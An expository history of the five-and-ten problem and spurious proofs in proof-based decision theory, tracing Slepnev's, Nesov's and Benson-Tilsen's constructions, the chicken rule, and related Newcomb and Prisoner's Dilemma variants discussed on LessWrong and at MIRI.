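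### Why the 2010 argument does not apply

The 2010 argument had concluded that Slepnev's earlier agent was safe if the correct result for each action had a short proof. Here the correct results do have short proofs, and the proof system is as reliable as before. But the argument also assumed that the agent itself finds all the short proofs and compares the results. That assumption fails here because A examines only one proof, after Q has discarded the ones that aren't spurious.

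In the 2010 argument, a misleading proof was self-defeating because the agent would combine it with the one that was not misleading and take the action that the two together ruled out.

In the 2012 construction, the system proves both "action 2 yields 10" and "action 2 yields at most 5". It can combine them to prove that A does not take action 2, which is true. This doesn't change the result, because A never sees the combined proof and has no rule that would make it act on it. A comment on *Decision Theories*, probably Nesov's, was later corrected to say that the trick is possible if the agent checks a specially contrived proof out of order.

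### How the failure can arise by accident

Slepnev worried that a programmer might write something like Q without noticing. He suggested changing U so that it runs a long and complicated computation before returning 10. A non-spurious proof that action 2 is best then has to work through that computation, and may become very long. The proof of X stays about as short as before, because it doesn't use the number 10 or anything else about that part of the program.

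A designer might try to save time by having the search check actions that are likely to have short proofs first. The search would then start with action 1 and might find the spurious proof before considering action 2. Slepnev called this ordering an "innocuous design decision". The problem can arise even if the proof checker works correctly and nobody wants to mislead the agent.

He also described a case in which the long computation ends in 0 instead of 10. The agent takes action 1, which is now the better choice, but it may do so because of the same spurious proof. A programmer who looked only at the agent's choices would see nothing wrong until the computation came out differently.

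A designer might still hope that short proofs tend to show what an action would really bring about. Scott Garrabrant put forward an informal conjecture about proof length and logical counterfactuals, and a later post, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, offers this case against it:

```
U():
    if A() = 1:
        if Peano arithmetic is consistent: return 10
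        otherwise:                         return 0
    otherwise: return 5

A():
    if Peano arithmetic proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 10": return 1
    otherwise: return 2
```

If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including the statement A tries to prove. A would then take action 1 and get 0, and the statement would be false. The statement can therefore be true only if Peano arithmetic is consistent. This argument can be formalized in Peano arithmetic, so if Peano arithmetic proved the statement, it would also prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent. So A finds no proof, takes action 2 and gets 5.

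Peano arithmetic can, however, prove "A() = 1 implies U() = 0". If A takes action 1, Peano arithmetic has proved the statement A searches for, and therefore its own consistency, so it must be inconsistent, and U returns 0. The proof takes only a few steps. Yet Peano arithmetic is, as far as anyone knows, consistent, so the natural answer to "what if A had taken action 1?" is that it would have got 10. Here A searches only for the result one would want it to find, not for a bad proof.

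### Could an ordinary search go wrong?

Slepnev's accidental case is plausible, but he did not prove that an ordinary search would fail in this way. In the thread, orthonormal asked whether someone could write a world program that made a chosen spurious proof come up first for an agent that goes through proofs in order of length and acts on the first one of the right form. Slepnev did not know whether this was possible.

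The commenter gRR made several attempts to write one. Slepnev objected mainly to the step before Löb's theorem. In his own construction, a proof of X guarantees that A takes action 1, because Q never stops at anything else. An agent that stops at the first suitable proof might find a proof about another action before it reached X, so "if X is provable, then X" no longer follows from reading the code. To rule out an earlier, conflicting proof, the agent would have to assume that its proof system is consistent.

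gRR then tried a world program that first looks for a proof of the spurious statement and, on finding one, pays 5 for action 1 and 0 for anything else. Löb's theorem applies to this version. But gRR soon noticed that the program always finds the proof, whatever agent is playing, so action 1 really is the best choice in that world. The agent takes it and has not been fooled.

gRR's last attempt gave the world program stronger axioms, Peano arithmetic plus the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and included an eleven-step proof. Slepnev questioned the second step, that if a suitable statement in favour of action 1 is true, no statement of the usual form in favour of another action can be true. gRR did not answer, and the step is wrong. If the agent takes action 1 and gets 5, then "A() = 2 implies U() = 5, and A() ≠ 2 implies U() ≤ 5" is also true, because A() = 2 is false, which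 makes the first half true. *Decision Theories* credits gRR with proving that a game with malicious code can fool an agent whose proof search is sound, but this argument does not prove it.

Years later, someone else raised much the same problem in *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*. The post doubts one step in the usual argument about an agent choosing between $5 and $10, which says that if the agent can prove that the $5 yields $5 and the $10 yields $0, it will take the $5. If the agent stops at the first useful proof, it cannot establish this step, since it might find a proof in favour of the $10 first. If it searches only for a proof of those two payoffs, the step is valid, but the programmer has hard-coded the search for a bad proof. Such an agent would either take the $5 or run forever.

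A commenter replied that the problem is how an agent that takes the $10 should picture the reasoning of an agent that takes the $5, and that this does not depend on one algorithm. The commenter added that a breakdown is "not at all inevitable", and that people usually have to change an algorithm before they can test it for a breakdown, so they break it deliberately to learn something. The original poster answered that this was a separate matter and again asked how the agent could prove the disputed step, which the reply had not explained.

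The complaint is right about Q, which can return only a proof of X. It is less damaging to A, which has no preference for action 1 and would take action 2 if it received a non-spurious proof. Slepnev's construction shows that checking every proof does not make such an agent safe, though a programmer could easily think it does. The construction does not show how often an agent that searches in a more natural order would choose the worse action.

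The construction also takes exponential time, because Q has to go through all proofs until it reaches the right one. Slepnev had first tried and failed to write a Q that built its proof directly from the steps of Löb's theorem. In the tournament thread, another commenter objected that the whole problem came from assuming unlimited computing power, and that a practical program would treat its own output as a fixed symbol and never analyse its own code. The user orthonormal replied that infinite searches were not the cause, because the first example of the problem had used a checker with a limit on the length of proofs.

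### Hiding the source code, and adding randomness

The commenter Dmytry proposed a similar remedy under Slepnev's post, in which the agent isn't given its own source code and treats its output as an unknown symbol whose value it can vary. Slepnev replied that A has to recognize statements about A in order to check the proofs it receives, which seems to require knowing its own code. Dmytry answered that Newcomb's problem already specifies that the Predictor predicts "you", so the agent can see where its choice matters. For less explicit problems, the agent could first look for copies of its code and replace each one with the symbol. This is close to Wei Dai's substitution and has the same difficulty with copies that look different from the original.

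Dmytry also suggested giving the agent a small chance of changing its mind. If A sometimes took action 2 by accident, it would sometimes get 10, and the claim that anything other than action 1 yields at most 5 would no longer be true merely because A never does anything else. The agent would have to compare the average payoff when it takes each action, since logic alone would no longer determine that A takes action 1.

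Slepnev objected that the world may contain several copies of the agent, as in Newcomb's problem if the Predictor runs a copy of the player. Suppose the agent intends to take one box, but each copy independently has a 1% chance of slipping and taking both. Whatever the player's copy does, the Predictor's copy takes one box 99% of the time, and the Predictor then fills box B. On average the player gets $990,000 for taking one box and $991,000 for taking both. Taking both therefore looks better by $1,000, which is the answer causal decision theory gives.

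The calculation is correct if both copies slip together, but then the programmer has to connect both to the same source of randomness, which amounts to telling the agent where its copies are. Dmytry replied that every physical agent has some uncorrelated randomness, and that this was too bad for theories that could not handle it. Slepnev said that the proof-based agents could cope with randomness in the world, but he doubted whether randomness alone could get rid of spurious proofs. He said it would be "cool" if someone found a way.

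A much later unsigned comment objected that A is not an updateless agent. UDT is supposed to choose among different mappings from inputs to actions, and A only accepts a proof about the one it has. Slepnev had called A only "UDT-ish". The objection leaves open whether a better version of UDT would be safe. But that version would need some account of what the other mappings would lead to, and the agents in these threads used material implication for that.

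### Which kinds of agent are vulnerable

Fallenstein took up that question in the note from MIRI's December 2013 workshop. She compared Slepnev's agents with one from a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff on "tiling agents", which build successors that reason as they do. The tiling agent has to prove that an action achieves its goal before taking it, but does not need to prove anything about the actions it rejects.

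When an agent takes an action because it has proved "if I take this action, I achieve my goal", the first half of the statement becomes true. If the proof system is sound, the second half must be true as well, so the proof cannot mislead the agent. An agent that looks for the highest utility also needs statements about the actions it does not take. The first half of each of those statements is false, which makes the whole statement true whether or not the second half is, so a sound system can prove a misleading one.

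A satisficer, which only wants its utility to reach some fixed level, can use the safe method. Suppose it may take $5 or $10 and wants at least $7. To take the $5, it would first have to prove "if I take the $5, I get at least $7". Taking the $5 would make that statement false, so a sound system cannot prove it, and the agent can only take the $10. The method does not always guarantee the larger bill, since a satisficer that wanted at least $5 could properly take either one.

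In practice, few agents could prove that an action is the best available, but the problem can still arise for agents that cannot. Fallenstein's example was the "meliorizer", which takes a default action unless it can prove, within a time limit, that another action is better. If the default is taking the $10, the agent might prove that the $10 yields only 1, as in the basic problem, and take the $5 instead. Having a default does not prevent this, because the agent has to prove something about the default to reject it. Fallenstein wrote that Slepnev's construction is easy to adapt to this case.

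Her note describes Slepnev's 2010 system as vulnerable and cites the 2012 construction as the example. However, the 2012 agent is a different program, and the 2010 argument still holds for the 2010 agent where the genuine proofs are short enough. But that protection comes from how the agent searches. A designer who changes the search, or gives the agent a world with longer proofs, can lose that protection even though every proof remains valid.

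## The repairs and the flaws found in them

### An agent that plays chicken

Slepnev and Nesov had a repair before anyone had written down an example of the failure. On 18 December 2011, three months before his construction with Q, Slepnev posted *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* and credited the basic idea to Nesov and himself. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can determine whether any given program will ever stop running, which no ordinary program can do in every case.

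The agent uses the oracle to find out what a proof system S, such as Peano arithmetic, can prove. To ask about a statement, it describes a program that goes through every proof in S and stops if it reaches one that proves the statement. The oracle answers at once whether that program ever stops, so the agent learns whether a proof exists without having to search for it. The agent's own program has three steps:

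```
A():
    1. for each action a:
           if S proves "A() ≠ a": return a
    2. for each action a:
           find a utility u such that S proves "A() = a implies U() = u"
           if there is none: give up with an error
    3. return the action with the highest u found in step 2
```

Step 1 is the chicken rule, which Slepnev called playing chicken with the universe. If S ever proved that the agent would not take some action, the agent would take that action and make the statement false. So if S is sound, it can't prove that the agent won't take a particular action, and step 1 never triggers.

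Slepnev tested the agent on the same Newcomb program as in 2010, where action 1 is taking only box B and action 2 is taking both boxes. Two lemmas show that it takes one box:

- **Lemma 1.** S proves that action 1 yields 1,000,000 and that action 2 yields 1,000. Both results follow from the code of U alone.
- **Lemma 2.** S proves no other utility for either action. Suppose it also proved that action 1 yields 42. U cannot return both 42 and 1,000,000, so S could combine the two results and prove that the agent does not take action 1. The agent would then act on step 1 and take an action that S had ruled out. S would have proved something false, which a sound system cannot do.

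The agent therefore finds only the two correct utilities in step 2, and in step 3 it takes one box and gets the million. The argument also covers a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical agents. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agent can prove that its twin will make the same choice, so it cooperates.

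Slepnev's 2010 agent already had some protection against spurious proofs, provided that its limit on proof length was high enough. The chicken rule provides this protection directly. The rule would also have stopped the March 2012 construction, where any proof of X lets the system prove that A does not take action 2. If A followed the rule, it would respond by taking action 2, which would make X false. A sound system would therefore have no proof of X for Q to find.

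### What the oracle adds

Slepnev disliked the 2010 agent's limit on proof length, which he called a "magic constant", because nothing in the world program determines its value. If the limit is too low, the agent misses the genuine proofs. If there is no limit and the agent stops at the first result it finds for each action, it may stop at a spurious one.

The oracle covers proofs of every length, so the programmer doesn't have to choose a limit. It also doesn't matter which proof comes first, because S proves only one utility for each action. Slepnev valued this mainly because it defined the best action relative to S. If S proves that some action is optimal, the agent takes it. Nobody can build such an agent, but he wrote in the comments that the group was trying to define optimization mathematically and was not yet trying to make a good optimizer.

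One commenter doubted that a halting oracle could answer questions about programs that consult the oracle, as A and U do. Slepnev replied that the agent only asks about proof searches. A proof search doesn't consult the oracle, even if the statement to be proved is about a program that does. The Newcomb proof in S seems to require only one fact about the oracle, that it always gives the same answer to the same question.

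Another commenter argued that the result refuted itself, because if one can prove that the agent takes one box, one can also prove that it does not take both, and the chicken rule should then make it take both. Others replied that, as in 2010, the agent cannot follow the argument itself, because Lemma 2 assumes that S is sound and S cannot prove its own soundness. Someone analysing an agent that uses Peano arithmetic can work in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound.

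Step 2 is a more serious restriction. If S cannot prove a utility for some action, the agent has to "break down and cry", and Slepnev said it was easy to write a world program that made this happen. He hoped that the worlds where it doesn't happen would roughly match the "fair" problems, in which utility depends only on what the agent does, but he admitted he had no strong argument for this. A world that rewards agents for running a particular algorithm is unfair, since for any decision theory somebody can write a world that punishes it.

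### From "inconsistent" to "unsound"

Slepnev first wrote in Lemma 2 that if the agent took an action S had ruled out, S would be inconsistent. He later struck out "inconsistent", wrote "unsound", and thanked Misha. A comment, evidently Misha's, explains the mistake. S would have proved something false, but it would be inconsistent only if it also proved that the agent *does* take the action. Suppose the agent checks action 2 before action 1, and S proves that the agent does not take action 1. To prove that the agent does take action 1, S would have to prove that the check on action 2 finds nothing, meaning that S has no proof of "A() ≠ 2". An inconsistent system proves everything, so proving that even one statement has no proof amounts to proving that S is consistent, which S cannot do.

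The change of word matters because a consistent but unsound system can lead this agent to the wrong choice. Commenters worked out the general case later in the thread. To apply it to Newcomb's problem, let S be Peano arithmetic with the added false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", and let the agent check action 1 first.

1. S proves that it is itself inconsistent, and therefore that it proves everything, including "A() ≠ 1".
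2. According to the agent's code, the agent takes action 1 if S proves "A() ≠ 1". So S proves "A() = 1".
3. S therefore also proves "A() ≠ 2".
4. In reality S is consistent. Since it proves "A() = 1", it does not prove "A() ≠ 1", and the agent's check on action 1 finds nothing. Its check on action 2 finds the proof from line 3, so the agent takes both boxes.

The agent gets $1,000 without ever comparing the payoffs. Consistency is therefore too weak an assumption for Lemma 2.

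The original word, "inconsistent", was right in one case. A commenter, apparently Slepnev, showed that S would be inconsistent if it proved that the agent does not take the first action the agent checks. S could then prove that this proof exists and, from the agent's code, that the agent does take the action. Both this argument and the example above assume that S can prove the oracle's answers are correct.

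### Two proposals from the comments

A commenter suggested dropping the chicken rule and using proof length to separate good conditionals from bad, or "silly", ones. "If P then Q" would be silly if the system had a proof that P is false, or a proof that Q is true, that was shorter than any proof of the conditional itself. In Newcomb's problem, "if the agent takes one box, it gets nothing" would be silly if the shortest way to prove it was to prove first that the agent does not take one box.

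People had already made this proposal on the workshop list. The reply was that somebody could tweak the proof system to make some proofs longer than others, and so lead the agent into a trap based on Löb's theorem. A proof that the agent behaves well would therefore have to depend on the exact lengths of proofs in a particular system, and nobody knew how to reason formally about those lengths.

The same commenter had noticed that Lemma 1 needs only the code of U, and wondered whether an agent could trust any conditional provable without looking at A. This would work if the agent knew which part of the world program was A, but copies of A may be hard to recognize, as with Wei Dai's substitution.

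The other proposal assumed that each agent, including A, has a small chance p of being replaced by a program that picks an action at random. No action is then impossible, so the agent can work out how likely a payoff is given an action. The commenter meant the replacement only as an aid to the agent's proofs and did not want the agent to behave randomly.

Suppose the agent has found a proof that it takes both boxes unless it is replaced. A random program picks one box half the time, so the agent takes one box with probability p/2. The commenter also let the world go wrong with probability p, in which case it pays nothing or a million with equal probability. The calculation then goes:

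- The probability of taking one box and getting nothing is p/2 × p/2 = p²/4. Dividing by p/2 gives p/2 as the probability of getting nothing, given one box.
- The probability of taking one box and getting a million is p²/4 + (p/2)(1 − p). Dividing by p/2 gives 1 − p/2.

If p is 1%, taking one box wins the million 99.5% of the time, so the agent takes one box. The proof that it would take both boxes cannot mislead it.

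Slepnev objected that the world program calls A twice, once for the prediction and once for the choice. The term (p/2)(1 − p) counts box B as full whenever the agent is replaced and the world works normally. This is right only if the Predictor's copy is also replaced, by a program that makes the same random choice. If the copies are replaced independently, the Predictor's copy still takes both boxes with probability 1 − p/2. With p at 1%, a player who takes one box then finds the million only 0.5% of the time, and taking both boxes looks better by $1,000, as in Slepnev's later reply to Dmytry.

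Slepnev agreed that replacing the copies together would solve Newcomb's problem, but thought the assumption was too strong. The commenter answered that nobody has to carry out the replacement, so one can define the probabilities in any way. The agent would still have to find its copies, and the commenter thought it could identify them as the parts of the world it could not immediately predict. Slepnev wanted a "crisp" definition that did not rely on the agent's own fuzzy judgement.

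### Agents without an oracle

*Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, posted on 29 January 2012, dropped both the oracle and the chicken rule. It started from a gap in step 3, where the agent has to find the highest utility. If utilities can be any real numbers, no general method can decide whether two of them are equal, even with a halting oracle. The post's agent instead spends a set time searching for proofs of "A() = a implies U() ≥ u", where u is a rational number, and takes the action with the highest u.

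The change from "equals" to "at least" protects the agent. If it has proved that taking one box yields at least 1,000,000, it will take an action for which it has proved at least that much. In a sound system, what it has proved about the action it takes must be true, so it will get a million or more. In Newcomb's problem, it can do that only by taking one box. A spurious proof that one box yields nothing does no harm, because the agent uses the highest figure it has proved for each action.

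One commenter thought it would be better to prove upper and lower limits on the value of each action, and act once the ranges no longer overlapped. The post's author replied that this would bring the problem back. If S quickly proved that the agent does not take one box, it could then prove that taking one box is worth exactly 0 and taking both is worth exactly 1,000, so the agent would take both. The commenter pointed out that adding the chicken rule would prevent this.

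Slepnev thought the proposal looked mostly right but wanted to remove its time limit, the same goal that had led him to the oracle. In 2013 someone suggested doing this by letting the agent consult an oracle about all proofs of this form and return an error if there was no highest u. By Löb's theorem, that agent always returns an error. If S proved that the agent returns an error, it would rule out every action and could then prove any minimum for each of them. There would be no highest u, so the agent would return an error. This reasoning can be formalized in S, so S proves that the agent returns an error.

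Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, kept the chicken rule but required the agent to avoid predicting its decision only until it has made the decision. He compared the rule to the standard proof that no ordinary program can do what a halting oracle does. If such a program existed, a second program could look up the first program's prediction about it and do the opposite. An agent without an oracle can use this trick, called diagonalization, against its own proof system.

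Suppose the genuine proofs for Newcomb's problem have length L, so the agent finds them by searching all proofs up to that length. If it also found a proof that one box yields nothing, the two conflicting proofs would combine into a proof, slightly longer than 2L, that it does not take one box. The agent therefore first searches proofs up to about that length and does the opposite of any prediction it finds about its own action. If S is sound, this first search finds no such prediction, so there is no spurious proof of length L or less.

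The programmer has to know L in advance. A commenter called endoself noticed a further difficulty. The length of the guarded search is part of the agent's code, so making the search longer could lengthen the proofs about the agent and increase L. Nesov agreed that this was possible in general, though not in his example, where the genuine proofs don't depend on the agent's code.

Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits*, also from March 2012, dealt with the need to know L. His new agent takes the first results it finds about its actions, then uses the diagonal method to guard them against spurious competitors. The second step searches proofs up to a much greater length, set by a fast-growing function. One commenter could not see why the function had to grow fast and thought L + 1 would be enough. Nesov calculated that it would not, since a proof that combines two conflicting results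 can be more than twice as long as the proof of either one.

Nesov also wanted to extend the rule to other agents' decisions. Suppose the Predictor in Newcomb's problem is weak and the player can simulate it. The player can work out the prediction and will then take both boxes regardless, so the Predictor has to leave box B empty. Nesov suggested that the player should keep itself from working out the prediction too early, by taking both boxes if it quickly proves that the Predictor expects it to take only one. Wei Dai asked how an agent would know which parts of the world to treat this way, and called this a "potentially show-stopping problem". Nesov answered that he was collecting uses of a trick and did not claim to have a complete algorithm.

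### The order of the checks

Slepnev's 2011 post did not specify the order in which step 1 checks the actions. On 8 March 2013 a LessWrong member published an example in which the order matters. Two agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma and both run the 2011 program with Peano arithmetic as S, but agent A checks "defect" first and agent B checks "cooperate" first. Each would cooperate with an exact copy of itself, but when they play each other, A stops with an error.

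Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so whatever it proves must hold even in the hypothetical case where it is inconsistent. In that case it proves everything, and each agent takes the action it checks first. A defects and gets 5, while B cooperates and gets 0. S therefore cannot prove that defecting gives A anything other than 5, or that cooperating gives B anything other than 0.

If A could prove that defecting yields 5, the highest payoff in the game, it would defect. Because the proof system is sound, A would then actually get 5, which requires B to cooperate. But B will not cooperate, because the highest payoff it can prove for cooperating is 0. So A can't prove any utility for defecting, and it stops at step 2.

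A commenter asked whether the agents could go through all the theorems of S and act on the first one that ruled out any action. The reply was that this would work only if S could prove that the two agents' orderings of the theorems lead to the same action.

Slepnev had claimed his result only for identical agents, so the example does not contradict it. The order of the checks is harmless in Newcomb's problem, because each action has the same payoff in the hypothetical case as in reality. Still, the repair is fragile, because two agents that run the same checks in a different order can fail to cooperate.

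### Why the rule is hard to replace

In *UDT with Known Search Order*, a paper for MIRI, Benson-Tilsen (2014) looked at what happens without the rule if an agent knows its own search order. His agent has an oracle and a list of possible utilities for each action. It goes down each list, uses the oracle to check whether Peano arithmetic proves that the action yields that utility, and records the first utility with such a proof. It then takes the action with the highest recorded utility.

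For each action, this agent can record only the true utility or the first utility on the list. If it records a false utility, Peano arithmetic proves two different utilities for that action and therefore proves that the agent won't take it. Peano arithmetic can then prove every utility for that action, so the agent stops at the first one on the list.

Suppose the list for the $10 starts with 0 and the list for the $5 starts with 5.

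1. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves that the agent does not take the $10. It then proves every utility for the $10, and the agent records 0.
2. For the $5, the agent records 5, which is both the true utility and the first on the list.
3. The agent takes the $5, so it does not take the $10.
4. Peano arithmetic can carry out lines 1 to 3, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent does not take the $10.

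The agent takes the $5 only because two lists are in the wrong order. Unlike the program Q, it doesn't search only for bad proofs. If both lists start with 0, the choice depends on how the agent breaks ties. This does not quite answer orthonormal's question about an agent that goes through proofs in order of length, since Benson-Tilsen's agent goes through utilities and gets its answers from an oracle. He notes that the usual five-and-ten argument assumes the agent will find a proof because one exists, and that this step requires substantial knowledge of the search order.

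The failure disappears if every list starts with a utility at least as high as any the world can yield. An agent that proves an action yields this utility will take that action, just as an agent with the chicken rule takes any action it proves it won't take. Benson-Tilsen proved that no other search order guarantees the best result for agents of this kind that know only their actions and the possible payoffs.

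He nevertheless called the strategy unappealing. An agent that uses it deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself. A commenter on the 2011 post had described a case in which this seems perverse. An agent that watches an exact copy of itself act in an identical situation should be able to conclude that it will do the same, but the chicken rule would then make it do something else. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe*, a later LessWrong post, describes an agent that always pictures a number just before choosing it, so a brain scan can show that it will choose the 5. If such an agent followed the rule and could read its own scans, it would have to choose the 10, and the scans would no longer be reliable. Nesov replied to such worries that the agent loses only the unconditional prediction. It can still prove what follows if it acts in a certain way, which is all it needs to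 choose.

Benson-Tilsen also left open whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. If the proof system is sound, the rule never takes effect, so an agent that trusted its proofs might delete it as useless.

His last objection is that the rule is hard to extend to probabilities. An agent certain of its choice would have to divide by zero to evaluate any other action. The obvious remedy is for the agent to immediately take any action with probability zero. But in a framework that Paul Christiano and others had developed for agents that assign probabilities to statements about their own beliefs, this may only raise the probability to an infinitesimal, which is above zero but smaller than any ordinary fraction.

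### Versions in provability logic

Later versions of UDT dropped the chicken rule as a separate step. They use provability logic, a formal system for reasoning about what can be proved (the □ in Löb's theorem), and describe both the agent and the world as logical formulas. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks its actions in order and takes the first one it can prove leads to that outcome. If it finds no proof for any outcome, it takes a default action.

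Benson-Tilsen's solution of starting each list with the highest utility in effect keeps the chicken rule. If the system ruled out an action, it could prove that the action leads to the best outcome, and the agent would act on that proof as soon as it looked for one. One participant said he no longer remembered why the group had needed the explicit rule. Another replied that the 2011 agent had looked for only one utility per action, and that evidential agents could still use the rule to avoid dividing by zero.

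A general result shows that this version does as well as possible, once it has strong enough axioms, if Peano arithmetic can prove that the outcome depends only on the action. But it can fail in other cases, as a variant of the five-and-ten problem shows. Action 2 always pays $5. Action 1 pays $10, unless Peano arithmetic proves that the agent will not take it, in which case it pays nothing. An agent that simply takes action 1 gets $10, because a sound system will not have proved that the agent doesn't take it.

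The agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic takes the $5:

1. It can easily prove that action 2 pays $5, so it will take action 1 only if it has first found a proof that action 1 pays $10 or $5.
2. Suppose it is also provable that action 1 pays nothing.
3. If the agent takes action 1, the two results about action 1 conflict, so Peano arithmetic proves that the agent does not take it. By the rules of this world, action 1 then pays nothing.
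4. So if it is provable that action 1 pays nothing, action 1 pays nothing. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves that action 1 pays nothing.

One can object that the world is unfair, since the payoff depends on what Peano arithmetic can prove about the agent as well as on what the agent does. Stronger axioms would solve this particular problem, though one can write a similar problem for them. The example is still troubling because the agent gets no warning that the problem is too hard for its proof system. Usually in such cases, the agent finds no proof for some action. Here it finds one definite payoff for each action, and one of them is intuitively wrong.

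The mistake has the same source as the failure in the 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma. To work out what would happen if it took action 1, an agent has to consider a case in which it takes that action. If it will not take the action, the only such cases that Peano arithmetic does not rule out are those in which Peano arithmetic is inconsistent and the agent acts because of the chicken rule, whether explicit or hidden. The payoffs in such a case are the ordinary ones in most problems, but not in this one.

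### The problem after 2014

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein described the two available formal versions of UDT as partial attempts and wrote that no fully satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals yet existed. One version used graphs, as TDT does, and the other used proof search. A later proposal on LessWrong handled simple five-and-ten decisions for agents that prove things about themselves. But a commenter pointed out that its counterfactuals were basically those of causal decision theory, so it might fail on the problems that had made the group want UDT.

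Work on UDT has also moved from proofs toward probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, dated 11 March 2025, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport studied when an agent that maximizes expected utility would want to leave its own decision procedure alone. This is close to Benson-Tilsen's question of whether an agent would delete the chicken rule, but their theorems are about versions of UDT defined with probabilities. They proved, for example, that an agent using Wei Dai's original UDT would have no reason to prefer modifying itself, given several assumptions about the problem and the agent's knowledge. They called some of these assumptions strong and presented the results as sketches.

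The paper does not solve the five-and-ten problem. To evaluate an action, the agent calculates what to expect given the statement "I do this". Demski and colleagues note that this statement is neither a contradiction nor a certainty as long as the agent does not know the details of its own policy. The chicken rule was an attempt to guarantee that ignorance, but Demski and colleagues assume it. Their agent knows the rule it will use to choose, but not which action the rule will select. They conjecture, but have not proved, that for an agent with limited time to think, some further conditions on how it assigns probabilities to mathematical statements would be enough.

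## Other errors the threads caught, and errors they missed

People in the threads where the five-and-ten problem was found also refuted many other claims, including some by the group's most active members, which suggests that the problem wasn't just one lucky find. But they took months to correct some mistakes and never corrected others.

### A reason to submit a different program

In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky claimed that TDT was reflectively consistent, meaning that a TDT agent that could rewrite its own code would have no reason to change its decision rule. He limited the claim to problems where the payoff depends on the type of decision the agent makes and not on the exact algorithm that produces it.

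A commenter replied with a counterexample. Omega, the forum's usual name for the Predictor, invites a player to submit a program for a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Omega's own programs run TDT and cannot modify themselves. They know the code of the submitted program, but each has an even chance of facing that program or another TDT program. The payoffs are:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
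|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| Defect | 6 | 1 |

Suppose the player submits a program that runs causal decision theory, which always defects. If a TDT program cooperates, it gets 5 against another TDT program, which makes the same choice, and 0 against the submitted one, an average of 2.5. If it defects, either opponent defects too, and it gets 1. So it cooperates, and the submitted program gets 6. If the player submits a TDT program instead, everyone cooperates and it gets only 5. Even a player who follows TDT should therefore submit the causal program. A TDT agent that had to play in person would rewrite itself into something that defects if the stakes were high enough.

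Yudkowsky replied that the example fell outside the class of problems he had in mind. Omega's programs respond to how the submitted program makes its decision, so two algorithms can get different payoffs for the same move. His answer was fair, since the post had already stated the restriction, but the restriction excludes many games between programs that can read each other's code.

He also asked what would happen if Omega's programs threatened to defect whenever someone submitted a causal program. The causal program would then get 1, and the player would do better to submit a TDT program and get 5. But if Omega's programs carried out the threat, they would get 1 instead of an average of 2.5. Yudkowsky did not know whether such a threat could work, because that depended on who "acts first" in such a negotiation, which he considered another open problem.

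### A choice that seems to change pi

In February 2010 Drescher found that TDT gave the wrong answer in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor works out D, whether the agent would take only the large box if it saw a million dollars inside. A separate calculation, E, checks whether a certain digit of pi is 0. The predictor puts the million in the large box if exactly one of D and E is true. About nine digits in ten are not 0, so agents that would take one box usually find the million, and agents that would take both usually don't. Drescher therefore thought that an agent who sees the million should take only that box.

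Under TDT, the agent would take both boxes. The theory needs a test for which other calculations depend on the agent's decision, and that test used logical inference. An agent looking at the million knows that exactly one of D and E is true. If it supposes that it takes both boxes, D is false, so E must be true. The test therefore treats the digit of pi as depending on the agent's choice. The million appears to stay in the box whatever the agent does, so taking both boxes looks better by $1,000.

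LessWrong's page *All of Gary_Drescher's Comments + Replies* preserves part of the discussion. Yudkowsky proposed distinguishing mathematical facts that the agent learns by reasoning from those it learns by looking at the box. Supposing a different D would then change the contents of the box but not pi. Drescher asked whether someone who reads a theorem off the screen of an automatic theorem prover has learned it by reasoning or by observation. Yudkowsky said he could only hope that his rule was a special case of something more elegant.

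Drescher had a similar worry about UDT. One could write the same problem as a world program in which the predictor examines a fixed piece of code instead of the agent's own. The payout would be the same for the choice the agent really makes, but this version would recommend taking both boxes. Drescher agreed that it was the wrong version, but wanted a principle that ruled it out. Wei Dai answered that a real agent would consider every possible world program and use its inputs to work out which one it was in. In the examples, it would trust Omega's description. That still leaves open how to decide which program describes a problem correctly.

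### An agent that computes too much

Two months later, Drescher proposed the "agent simulates predictor" problem, a version of Newcomb's problem with a weak Predictor. He credited Wei Dai and others with similar examples based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Nesov later wanted to extend the chicken rule to handle Drescher's problem. The agent can run the Predictor's whole program, but the Predictor can only reason about the agent's program in general terms. This reasoning is enough to show that the agent will find out what is in box B and take both boxes, so the Predictor leaves box B empty. The agent gets $1,000, while an agent too weak to simulate the Predictor might have got the million. The problem is consistent, because the Predictor correctly expects the agent to take both boxes, though some readers thought it contradicted itself.

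A commenter objected that the Predictor might as well be a rock, since nothing it did depended on the agent's decision. Drescher agreed that this was true in UDT's sense of "depend", but he was asking whether that sense was the right one, and applying UDT could not settle that. The reply was that his argument showed "explicit dependence bias". Nesov (2010) uses this phrase in *Controlling Constant Programs* for favoring the place where a problem visibly uses the agent's action over less obvious places where the action also matters. The charge is odd, because Drescher was arguing that UDT left out one of the less obvious places.

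Nesov suggested that the agent should decide early, before simulating the Predictor, so that the Predictor could follow its reasoning. Drescher made this harder with two new versions of the problem. In one, the agent gets nothing unless it outputs a full simulation of the Predictor before naming its boxes. A commenter whose algorithm worked this way thought the agent could commit to one box first and finish the simulation afterwards. Drescher pointed out that the agent cannot prove any output is worth more than zero until it has proved the simulation correct, so the algorithm gives it no reason to commit. The commenter agreed that the algorithm would need changes. In the other version, which the commenter had no good answer to, the simulation is the key that decrypts the rules, so the agent has to complete it before learning what game it is playing.

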